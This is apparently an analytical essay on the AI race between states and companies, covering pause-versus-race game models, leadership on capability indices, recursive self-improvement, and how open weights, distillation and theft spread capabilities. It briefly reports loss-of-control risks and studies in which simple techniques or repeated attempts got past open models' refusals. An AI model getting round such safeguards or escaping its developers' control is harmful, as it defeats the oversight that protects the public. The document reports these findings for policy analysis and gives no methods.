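| C = 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

The three rows correspond to the three games. At C = 1, each state should race whatever the other does; at C = 5, it should do what it expects the other to do; and at C = 10, it should pause whatever the other does. The game changes at about C = 1.6 and C = 8.9. So a change in how bad two states think a catastrophe would be, compared with how good it would be to win, can move them from one game to another even if the technology stays the same.

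The answer is different if one state is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. It should pause once C is above about 1.4, even if its rival races, because it will probably win anyway and would rather win safely. The laggard should keep racing until C reaches about 3.6, because racing against a leader that pauses raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, a responsible leader therefore gives a less responsible laggard a better chance of winning, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". In that range, the leading country can't get its rival to pause just by setting a good example.

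Pausing becomes more attractive if the winner's advantage is smaller. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of a safe victory, for instance because it can buy the winner's medicines, the borders for equal states fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9. Roussel and colleagues say this agrees with the 2013 model and with a 2024 paper on technology races by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager. Greater uncertainty also helps. Doubling it lowers the borders to about 0.8 and 2.2. They describe this as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but in the formulas it makes the result of the race depend more on luck, so cutting corners helps less. If so, it could make states more careful even if they were sure that superintelligence was possible.

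The word "pause" is a little misleading here, because a state that pauses in this model can still win by building superintelligence more slowly and with no risk. In practice, nobody could win during a moratorium on superintelligence, and even very careful development would carry some risk. Both simplifications therefore make restraint look better than it would be. The model also treats each state as a single person, though an American president might face an election before any catastrophe arrived.

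Roussel and colleagues think the world may be moving towards conditions in which states would choose to pause. They cite growing public concern, warnings from scientists and the safety institutes that governments set up from 2023. This evidence shows that more people worry about AI, but not much about whether leaders think a catastrophe would be 1.6 or 9 times as bad as victory would be good. Some leaders seem to be thinking mainly about victory, as when President Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September 2026.

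### The case for an American lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published an influential argument for racing in June 2024. He expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage. He thought China could still build it first, and feared that it could then impose totalitarian rule that nobody would ever be able to end. He therefore argued that the United States had to build it before China did.

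He also thought a lead would be good for safety, because the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy one by spending extra time on alignment when AI was improving fastest. He thought it could then use its strong position to negotiate an international safety regime. Later that year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

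The 2013 race model gives this argument some support, because a bigger lead makes the leader safer. At full enmity, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, and one that is 0.6 ahead chooses 0.6. But capabilities in the model are assigned by chance at the start, whereas a government has to speed up to gain its lead, and China could respond to that as it might to a merger of American companies.

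The leader also has to use its lead to work on safety. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that it would. They point out that the Trump administration wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern for whether a superintelligent system would be aligned. They also find it unclear how Aschenbrenner's plan would work. China would have to stand by while the United States built a decisive weapon, and then either accept American terms or be defeated with losses Americans could bear.

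Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, two of the main assumptions behind racing: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and want above all to survive. If both are true, an American project to build superintelligence would threaten the survival of China and Russia, because a decisive advantage would have to include the power to defeat their nuclear deterrents. China and Russia might then attack the project before it was finished.

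By their reasoning, the United States could avoid a serious risk of war in only three ways. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no Chinese rival to race against. The United States might hide its progress, but that would be hard for a project that needed so many chips, power stations and researchers. Or China might refrain from attacking because it thought it could win the race, but the race would then have to be very close, and the United States would have no lead that let it slow down to work on safety.

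Chinese spying worsens the United States' position whether it succeeds or fails. If China can steal American research, it can keep up at little expense. If it can't, it has more reason to consider force. This argument is probably too stark, because China could steal enough to stay a year behind and accept that gap.

Katzke and Futerman also cite Intelligence Rising, a strategy game that Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues described in 2024. In it, players compete to develop advanced AI. States that fell behind regularly went to war with the leader. They were likely to feel justified if no treaty protected their independence after someone else had built a radically transformative system. The game shows that people in that position can be tempted to attack. It is poor evidence of how often real governments would do so, because players don't face real deaths and the results depend on the designers'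 assumptions about the technology.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a state would attack to prevent a rival from building superintelligence. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until a late stage, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States risking nuclear war over apparently harmless data centres. But they note that the United States did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They think an attack would be more likely if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. They also worry about Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and whose status China already disputes.

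### Would winning be worth it?

Even if there is no war, the winner might lose control of what it has built. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely this is, but they argue that anyone who expects a decisive advantage should consider loss of control more likely and more serious than other people do. A system that could defeat every army in the world could also defeat its owner's. A decisive advantage would also probably require a sudden leap in capability, because rivals would quickly copy a gradual improvement, and a sudden leap would give researchers the least time to find out whether their methods of control still worked.

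This belief brings competitors closer to the game of worthless victory, but isn't enough to put them in it. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if the United States holds back. Because the United States regards a Chinese victory as no better than a loss of control, it will race, even though it accepts that it might destroy humanity. A deal that brought the chance of China going ahead below 10% would lead it to hold back.

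Supporters of racing could reply that progress in AI makes AI safer, because researchers need advanced systems to study and those systems may be able to help with the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this is partly true. They answer that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation before the next one replaces it. Much safety research also consists of testing whether a system is dangerous, and a bad result is of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping. Other precautions depend more on people than on machines, and legislatures can't pass good laws twice as fast just because AI is improving twice as fast.

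Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question how much the winner would gain. A system at what they call capability level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15, but not one at level 29. It is far from certain that any developer could get and keep such a large lead. The winner would also face the danger of a coup at home, as a single national project would.

They revise the prisoner's dilemma to reflect these arguments. They lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of the added risks, and the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner may not dominate. They also raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because cooperation could bring benefits. Together, these changes turn the game into a stag hunt. All of them are reasonable, but nobody has measured how large they should be. If they had only lowered the value of a mutual race, racing would still be the better choice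 whatever the other side did.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say whether a state should race against a rival that will race whatever happens. They consider such a rival unrealistic, because a state can influence its rival through agreements, or perhaps by threatening to sabotage its project. This leaves a gap in their argument, since supporters of racing fear exactly this kind of rival. In a stag hunt, though, even a small chance of persuading the rival can be worth a great deal. It makes sense for a country to find out whether its rival can be persuaded before it starts to race, because racing may lead a persuadable rival to race too.

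Dung co-wrote Roussel and colleagues' paper as well as the two papers with Hellrigel-Holderbaum, so agreement among the three papers is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent teams would be. Two of Roussel's other co-authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025. These ties are a reason to check the papers' assumptions instead of relying on how many papers agree, but they don't make the arguments wrong.

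### How talk of a race can start one

In a stag hunt, unlike a prisoner's dilemma, a country's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. An American official who says that China is racing gives other Americans a reason to race. Chinese officials who hear this, and see the United States speed up, then have a reason to race too. With the payoffs in the first table, a country that thought its rival had a 50% chance of holding back should hold back. If speeches and newspaper articles lowered its estimate to 30%, it should race, even if the rival's plans had not changed.

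Rendall and colleagues think something like this is happening. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studied the rhetoric of the AI race and concluded that people associated with the United States had constructed almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. Some of these people probably believe it. But technology companies do much of the lobbying, and they benefit if Congress thinks regulating them would help China. Rendall and colleagues compare this to earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats.

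Some observers find little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. The American government hasn't always acted as if it were in a race either, since it has loosened export controls and allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, that researchers still moved between countries, and that developers were publishing the weights of many leading models.

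Some evidence points the other way. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, and American opponents of a moratorium cite it as proof that China would not stop. Wu speaks for a company, not the Chinese government, though the government might well support him. In June 2026 Washington briefly cut off foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, a control one would expect in a race. No outsider knows what Chinese leaders say about superintelligence in private.

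The race among the leading American companies began without China, so it is not evidence of a race between the American and Chinese governments. Calling both a "race" can make commercial competition look like a national contest, which then becomes an excuse for not regulating the companies.

American actions, as well as American talk, could provoke China. A Chinese official who ignored every American speech could still worry about the size of American data centres and the restrictions on selling chips to China. Gentler language would do little good if the United States kept doing everything else that a racing country does.

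Some measures make sense even between countries that don't trust each other. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Rendall and colleagues suggest that states could likewise share ways of aligning AI, since no country would benefit if its rival lost control of a superintelligent system. Sharing these methods could make the winner of a race safer without requiring anyone to slow down. But it could also make racing more tempting, because governments would have less reason to hold back if they were less afraid of losing control.

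## Whether one developer can get far enough ahead

Much of the case for racing assumes that whoever builds the most advanced AI first will keep the lead and can do something decisive with it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this view the "dominance doctrine" and collects statements of it from people in AI companies and policy. It uses "decisive strategic advantage" to mean overwhelming military and economic dominance over the rest of the world. That is far more than having the best model, since a company could come top in every test for ten years and still have to obey a court.

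The argument is that one developer could get far enough ahead by automating AI research. Once AI systems can do most of the work of improving AI, progress no longer depends on how fast human experts can work. The first developer to reach this point improves its systems faster than anyone else, then uses the better systems to improve them faster still, until nobody can catch up. It then designs new weapons and defences that let it disarm its rivals with little loss to itself. By using or threatening to use that power, it shuts down every other AI programme and makes its position permanent. The argument assumes that the developer can control the systems it has built.

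If the argument is right, one lab could still end up far ahead, however many companies are competing now. Some people in the industry have believed a version of this argument. Anthropic told investors in a 2023 pitch deck that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Aschenbrenner thought a lead of a few months could be decisive if AI began to improve explosively.

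### First place since GPT-4

So far no developer has pulled away like this. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of more than 50 tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models took the lead, including Claude 3 Opus. They held it for a median of about seven weeks and a maximum of 98 days.

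These figures make the contest between companies look more open than it was, because a company replacing its own best model counts as a change of leader. OpenAI led for 194 days in a row from September 2024, first with o1-mini and then with o1. By Epoch's scores, it also led from June 2025 to June 2026, except for about three weeks when Google's Gemini 3 Pro was ahead. Anthropic would have taken first place on 5 February 2026 if OpenAI had not released a slightly higher-scoring model the same day.

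But OpenAI's lead was often very thin. In June 2026, its best model scored 161.3 and Anthropic's scored 161.0, well within the margin of error. By October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra level at 169, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166. At the pace the top score had risen between August 2025 and April 2026, about 1.3 points a month, Google was a little over two months behind. Google's best score in early September had been 157, from a smaller model, so it had closed most of the gap in about six weeks.

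Other American companies were further back. Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, scored about as well as the leading model of four months earlier. The Grok model that Elon Musk's xAI released that month was more than eight months behind. No Chinese model has led the index since 2023, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

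A difference of two or three points doesn't mean much, because Epoch recalculates scores as it adds tests and models. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave Astra 166 points, three fewer than it had in October, a revision as large as the gap between Google and the leaders. Lee also found that Astra led in mathematics while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led in software engineering, which is probably closer to the work of improving AI than mathematics is.

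The order also depends on who measures it. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, put Google much further behind in late October. In November, *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported a ranking by Arena, where users compare anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer. In that ranking, Google held the first three places and OpenAI had no model in the top ten.

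| Ranking | First | Next company | Third company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch index, October 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI, 169 | Google, 166 | – |
| Artificial Analysis, October 2026 | Anthropic, 58 | OpenAI, 57 | Google, 50 |
| Arena user votes, November 2026 | Google, 1527 | Meta, 1511 | Anthropic, 1506 |

Arena measures what people like, so it is the least relevant of the three rankings to the dominance argument. On the other two, no developer had a clear lead by November. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days that month, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook one of Google's new models on the Artificial Analysis index. On Epoch's index, Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were the top two.

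None of these rankings include unreleased models. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reports that in late July 2026, OpenAI was briefing officials in Washington on Astra while GPT-5.6 was its newest released model. Lee later scored Astra four points above GPT-5.6 Sol, which is about three months of progress at the earlier pace. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that a research system using an unreleased Anthropic model proved a conjecture about quantum computing that had been open since 2008. Several companies have unreleased models, so the gaps between those models may be no bigger than the gaps between released ones. But if a company stopped releasing its best models, it would appear to fall behind in the rankings at the same time as its lead became important.

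### Why leads have been short

Methods spread quickly. The o1 models were the first that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, and they gave the company its 194-day lead. By February 2025, about five months after o1-mini came out, DeepSeek, xAI and Anthropic all had reasoning models. Once competitors knew that the approach worked, they could put their own researchers on it without needing OpenAI's code.

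Researchers also move between companies. Axios reports that Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, left to lead OpenAI's work on AI that improves itself. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left with several leading colleagues to found Discovery Loop, which aims to automate machine-learning research. No company can stop departing researchers from using what they remember, and several companies are now working on self-improving AI, which is supposed to put one of them permanently ahead.

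Investors have been willing to back many competitors. Recursive Superintelligence, another start-up working on self-improving AI, has raised hundreds of millions of dollars. Discovery Loop has money from two venture capital firms and computing power from Google, the company its founders left. A developer that falls behind can therefore often raise enough to try again. It can also buy or rent advanced chips, at least in countries where the American government allows their sale.

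Some of this might change if AI did most of the research. Rivals would have fewer people to hire from a laboratory with few human researchers, and those people might not know its newest methods. Chips would matter more, because a company with twice as many could run twice as many AI researchers. But a thief who copied the model's weights would get both the results of the laboratory's research and an AI that could do more of it.

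### The same lag at different speeds

Suppose that capability, on some measure, doubles every T months, and that a follower reaches each level L months after the leader. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

2^(L/T)

A developer with a four-month lead is twice as capable as its follower if capability doubles every four months, and 16 times as capable if it doubles every month.

| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months | Every month |
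|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 months | 1.5 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 7 months | 2 | 3.4 | 11 | 128 |

Two months is roughly Google's lag in October 2026. Four months is the average for the best open-weight models since January 2026, according to Epoch AI, and seven is the average for Chinese models since 2023. The seven-month doubling time is a 2025 estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures capability by how long a person would need for the tasks that AI can complete. If the leader is ahead by a factor of 16 on this measure, its AI can do in one go a job that takes a person 16 days, while the follower's can manage only one day's work, but this doesn't mean the leader has 16 times as much power.

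Once AI does the research, the gap between leader and follower may keep growing as a ratio, as believers in dominance expect, without growing in time. In the table, when progress speeds up for everyone, the ratio rises from 2 to 16 while the follower stays exactly four months behind. The leader therefore has only four months to turn its technical advantage into something lasting, unless it can also delay the follower, for example by buying up the chips or by attacking. If progress then levelled off, the follower would catch up completely.

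The leader may also have to stop selling its best models, because competitors can use them for their own research and so get some of the benefit of any acceleration. Ending those sales would mean giving up revenue when the leader most needed money for chips.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

The companies say that AI already speeds up their work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company is handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems. It says this could eventually lead to "recursive self-improvement", in which a system designs and develops its own successor without human help. It adds that nobody has reached that point and that it is not inevitable.

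Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, gather the numbers behind such claims. Anthropic's engineers merged roughly eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Technical workers in a METR survey thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic reported a figure of about 4 for Claude Mythos Preview. These numbers measure activity or people's impressions, and an engineer who merges eight times as much code does not necessarily make eight times as many discoveries.

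To find out whether the effect could feed on itself, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three numbers. One is how much faster AI methods improve when research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, which gives a value of 1. Another is how much capability rises as methods get more efficient, which they put at about 6.5 on a scale based on Epoch's index. The last is how much research productivity rises when AI gains one point on the index. They estimate this at about 9% since coding agents appeared, so the result is

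1 × 6.5 × 0.09 ≈ 0.6

If the result were above 1, progress would keep accelerating without any more people or chips. That would require each point on the index to raise research productivity by about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough", but they think the loops are getting stronger and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The 9% is the least reliable of the three numbers because it depends on the companies' own reports of how much AI helps their engineers. The companies have published almost nothing about how much they spend on running AI for research.

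Even a strong loop could stall. If two processes each use half the computing power, even an AI that cut one's use to zero would only double overall efficiency. Experiments may be another limit, since one estimate suggests they took about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. The need for human judgment may be a third. In a test described by Mantell and Stewart, six models attempted 11 tasks from Epoch's own work. The best did well at coding and data analysis but poorly at designing informative experiments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested newer models in November and found that none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

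For reasons like these, Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that progress will look more like a straight line than an explosion. It expects models to become central to developing new models, but with more of their work wasted or repeated as a laboratory puts more agents and compute on a problem. By contrast, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more, in an essay that akiranin quotes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement now inevitable?*.

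The argument for a single winner doesn't require a runaway loop. *Unbundling the intelligence explosion*, a blog post, describes a model in which the loop is too weak to sustain itself, but fully automating research still produces 3.5 years of progress in the first year. If that progress came evenly, a leader that automated its research four months before its follower would gain 14 months' worth of ordinary progress in that time. If capability ordinarily doubles every four months, the leader would then be about 11 times as capable as the follower, instead of twice as capable. This is only one model, with parameters its author chose, but it shows that a lead can still be dangerous when the loop is weak.

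Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace in September 2026, but Linford's newsletter reported on 7 November that, according to evaluators, the pace had now doubled. If that means capability doubles in half the time, and if it lasts, a follower four months behind would trail by a factor of 4 instead of 2. One such report doesn't establish that Anthropic is pulling away. OpenAI's newest model was still next to Anthropic's at the top of Epoch's index later that month, so either the extra speed had not yet reached released models or OpenAI had got faster too.

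Published scores may be a poor warning. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback from self-improvement with how quickly further progress gets harder. Self-amplification can begin before anyone sees progress speed up, and progress can also be fast without it. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has since released figures on how well its base models predict text and suggested using them to track the pace of progress. Figures like these would be more useful if every leading company published them and someone independent could check them.

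### Whether a lead would beat nuclear weapons

Suppose one developer did get several doublings ahead, and either had its government's support or controlled its government. Aschenbrenner thought the military advantage would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". Amadori and colleagues list suggested ways to gain such an advantage, including cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, huge swarms of drones, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for every missile.

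Missile defence would have to be almost perfect. If a country launched 300 warheads and the defence had an independent 99% chance of stopping each one, the chance of stopping them all would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. At 99.9% it would be about 74%, which still leaves a one-in-four chance of losing at least one city. The defending country could improve its odds by destroying most of the weapons before launch, but some nuclear states keep part of their arsenal on submarines, and it would have to find all the submarines at nearly the same moment.

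Time is also a problem for the attacker. AI might design an interceptor in an afternoon, but mining the metal, building the factories and testing the result would take longer, and rivals with satellites could watch much of it happen. An attacker only four months ahead might not finish before the follower had similar designs. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow abilities, such as making training more efficient, from broad ones that affect the rest of the economy. AI could advance quickly in the narrow abilities but not the broad ones, so a laboratory whose lead was mainly in training AI might have nothing unusual to offer an army.

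A cyberattack needs no factories, so it is probably the more serious possibility. According to thezvi, American security agencies issued a joint statement in December 2026 on recent advances in cryptography and hacking, and eight large technology companies joined the government in urging a rapid switch to new forms of encryption. A laboratory that made such an advance in secret might be able to read other governments' messages for a while. But to disarm them, it would have to disable every system that could order or carry out a nuclear strike, including any not connected to a network.

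A superintelligent system might still be able to neutralize a rival's arsenal. People who reason from today's weapons may fail to imagine the method, much as the Aztecs could not have foreseen how the conquistadors would defeat them, a comparison that Amadori and colleagues quote from another paper. But the leader would have to risk its own cities on a method that it could never fully test against a real arsenal. A rival can deter the leader as long as the leader doubts that it could stop every missile, even if the rival isn't sure that its missiles would get through.

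A large lead could still be valuable without conquest. The leader's country might grow richer, spy better, and make access to its AI conditional on concessions. Nuclear weapons are little use against this kind of pressure, since no government would start a nuclear war over access to AI. Several powers would remain, but they would be very unequal, and the weaker ones would have strong reason to keep building their own AI.

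## How open models and falling costs multiply the parties

A weaker power can get its own AI without repeating everything the leader did. It can download a model that someone else has published, train a copy on another model's answers, steal the model itself, or wait until training becomes cheap enough. The spread of a capability to more actors by any of these routes, called proliferation, makes coordination harder because an agreement has to cover everyone able to do what it forbids, and that group keeps growing.

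### Four ways for a capability to spread

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers set during training, anyone with suitable computers can run the model without paying for that training. They can also train it further on their own data, which costs far less than training a model from scratch. But they usually can't rebuild it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers 16 notable open releases, none of which came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI requires. "Open weights" therefore describes them more accurately than "open source".

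Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer puts many questions to a strong model, often through the same paid access that any customer can buy, and trains its own model to give similar answers. This spares the developer much of the trial and error that went into the original. The strong model's owner can hide its reasoning and close suspicious accounts, but paying customers still have to see the answers. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports a widespread belief that Chinese companies made much of their recent progress this way, which several of them dispute.

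Some skills may be harder to copy than others. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it failed in all 41 tasks to produce the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The best American models succeeded in 20 of the 41 on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the difference. Nobody has shown this, but it would make sense if companies stop their models from writing exploits for customers, because those answers would then not be available to train a copy.

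Anyone who steals a model's weights has the model itself. A trillion weights at one byte each take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A connection carrying 100 megabytes a second could copy them in under three hours. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND listed 38 distinct ways of attacking a developer to get them. A leak can have the same result. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted the weights publicly online.

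Developers can also train a comparable model independently. This is easier for a follower than for the pioneer because methods and researchers move between companies. Better methods and chips also keep making training cheaper.

These routes can combine. Anyone can distil a published model, for instance, and its developer has no accounts to close.

### Why nobody can take a model back

Anthropic could disable two of its models within hours in June 2026 because the weights were on computers it controlled. A developer that has published a model's weights can delete its own copy, but not the copies on other people's machines. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* therefore calls the risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible" once someone releases a dangerous model with open weights.

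Many of the safeguards on a closed model lie outside its weights. The company watches for misuse, filters questions and answers, and bans customers who break the rules. None of this applies to someone running an open model privately. The developer can train the model itself to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often reverse that with more training. Even without such retraining, recent open models put up little resistance in AISI's tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, occasionally refused a task, but a few repeat attempts got past the refusal.

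Some developers do take precautions before publishing. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai, another Chinese company, thought its GLM-5.3 so capable of exploiting security flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks in August 2026 to test and strengthen its controls. The delay seems to have achieved little. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. They wrote this for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but their result agrees with British and American government tests of other open models.

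### How far behind open models are

The open-weight lag is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open one that is about as good. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the lag at three months on average, or about 7 points on its capabilities index. For the period since January 2026, it put the lag at four months and 8 points, which is too small a change to establish a trend.

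The newest figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which compares each major open model with the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because nobody had published a better open model in the meantime. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, so the real lag could be longer.

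The American government's estimates are also longer. CAISI judged in April 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. It later found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, was similar overall to a model OpenAI had released six months earlier. The choice of tests may explain part of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a four-month lag on public tests might be nearly eight months. But some private testers run open models through outside hosting companies, which may run them badly and make the gap look bigger than it is.

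In AISI's hacking tests, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a closed model released nearly seven months earlier, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it used fewer of these simulations. Open models had lagged by six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry later found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 was the best open model at hacking and matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

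| Measured by | Ability | Open model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | Average of the best | 3 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average of the best | 4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |
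| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 at release, 3 a month later |

Forecasts disagree about whether the lag will grow or shrink. Tom's Hardware says it could grow to nine months for Chinese models, because the American government has tightened the rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies and American developers are getting better at preventing distillation. Mozilla puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of task models can complete. It estimates that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. That would be surprising while the closed developers have so many more chips, so at least one of the trends probably won't last.

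Whether the lag is three months or nine hardly matters for negotiating a treaty, because treaty talks can take much longer than either. The talks that followed the Baruch Plan lasted three years.

### A thousandfold fall in cost

Independent training takes longer to spread than a download, but it gives a country or company the ability to build the next model as well as use the last one. How quickly it spreads depends largely on how fast the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls. If the cost falls by a factor of r each year, the number of years it takes to fall a thousandfold is

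ln 1000 / ln r

Suppose that a certain capability costs $1 billion to reach today. The table shows what it would cost later at three different rates.

| Fall per year | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time until $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | $333 million | $111 million | $37 million | 6.3 years |
| 6-fold | $167 million | $28 million | $4.6 million | 3.9 years |
| 16-fold | $63 million | $3.9 million | $0.2 million | 2.5 years |

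A handful of companies and governments can spend a billion dollars on one model. Thousands of organisations could find a million.

The slowest of these rates has the best support. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold fall per year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Cheaper chips lower the cost further. If a dollar buys a third more computing each year, a threefold fall in compute becomes a fourfold fall in cost.

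A 16-fold fall is well outside the range, but a follower may reduce its training compute faster than the field as a whole. By Epoch AI's estimates, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 3.3 × 10^25 operations to train and scored 142 on the index. Three months later, DeepSeek published a model with the same score that took 4 × 10^24, about an eighth as many. Converting this to a yearly rate would be misleading, because the result would be in the thousands. The estimates are rough, and the first developer to reach a level has seldom found the way that takes the least compute. But the example suggests that a follower can save a lot of compute.

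All these figures leave out salaries, data and failed experiments, so building a laboratory costs much more than its final training run. They also give the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability. The leaders can spend what they save on bigger models, so a country that can afford last year's best model may be no closer to this year's. Falling costs are therefore a serious threat to an agreement meant to keep a dangerous ability, such as designing a pathogen, out of everyone's hands, but less of a threat to one meant to preserve someone's lead.

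The same trend can undermine a limit on compute. If governments had banned all training runs larger than GPT-4's in March 2023, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, published in January 2026, would still have been legal, because Epoch AI estimates that it took a little over a quarter of GPT-4's compute. It scored 22 points above GPT-4 and only 2 below GPT-5. The ban might still have hindered Moonshot, which may have needed methods that other companies had worked out on larger models. The MAGIC consortium would have set a stricter limit of 10^24 operations, about a sixth of what Kimi K2.5 used. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, a model as good as Kimi K2.5 would fit under that limit by late 2027.

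Running a model is getting cheaper too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card match frontier performance within a year. AISI compared prices for tasks that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could both reliably solve, and found that Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost 28 cents.

### How much time an agreement among the leaders buys

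If the leading American companies agreed tomorrow to stop making their models more capable, the best followers would probably catch up within a year. They might then take much longer to move ahead, because part of their speed comes from copying the leaders' methods and training on their outputs, and they would have nothing new to copy. A four-month lag behind leaders who are still advancing is therefore poor evidence of how fast the followers would progress on their own. The agreement would gain at least a few months and perhaps a few years, but it would not give the leaders permanent control.

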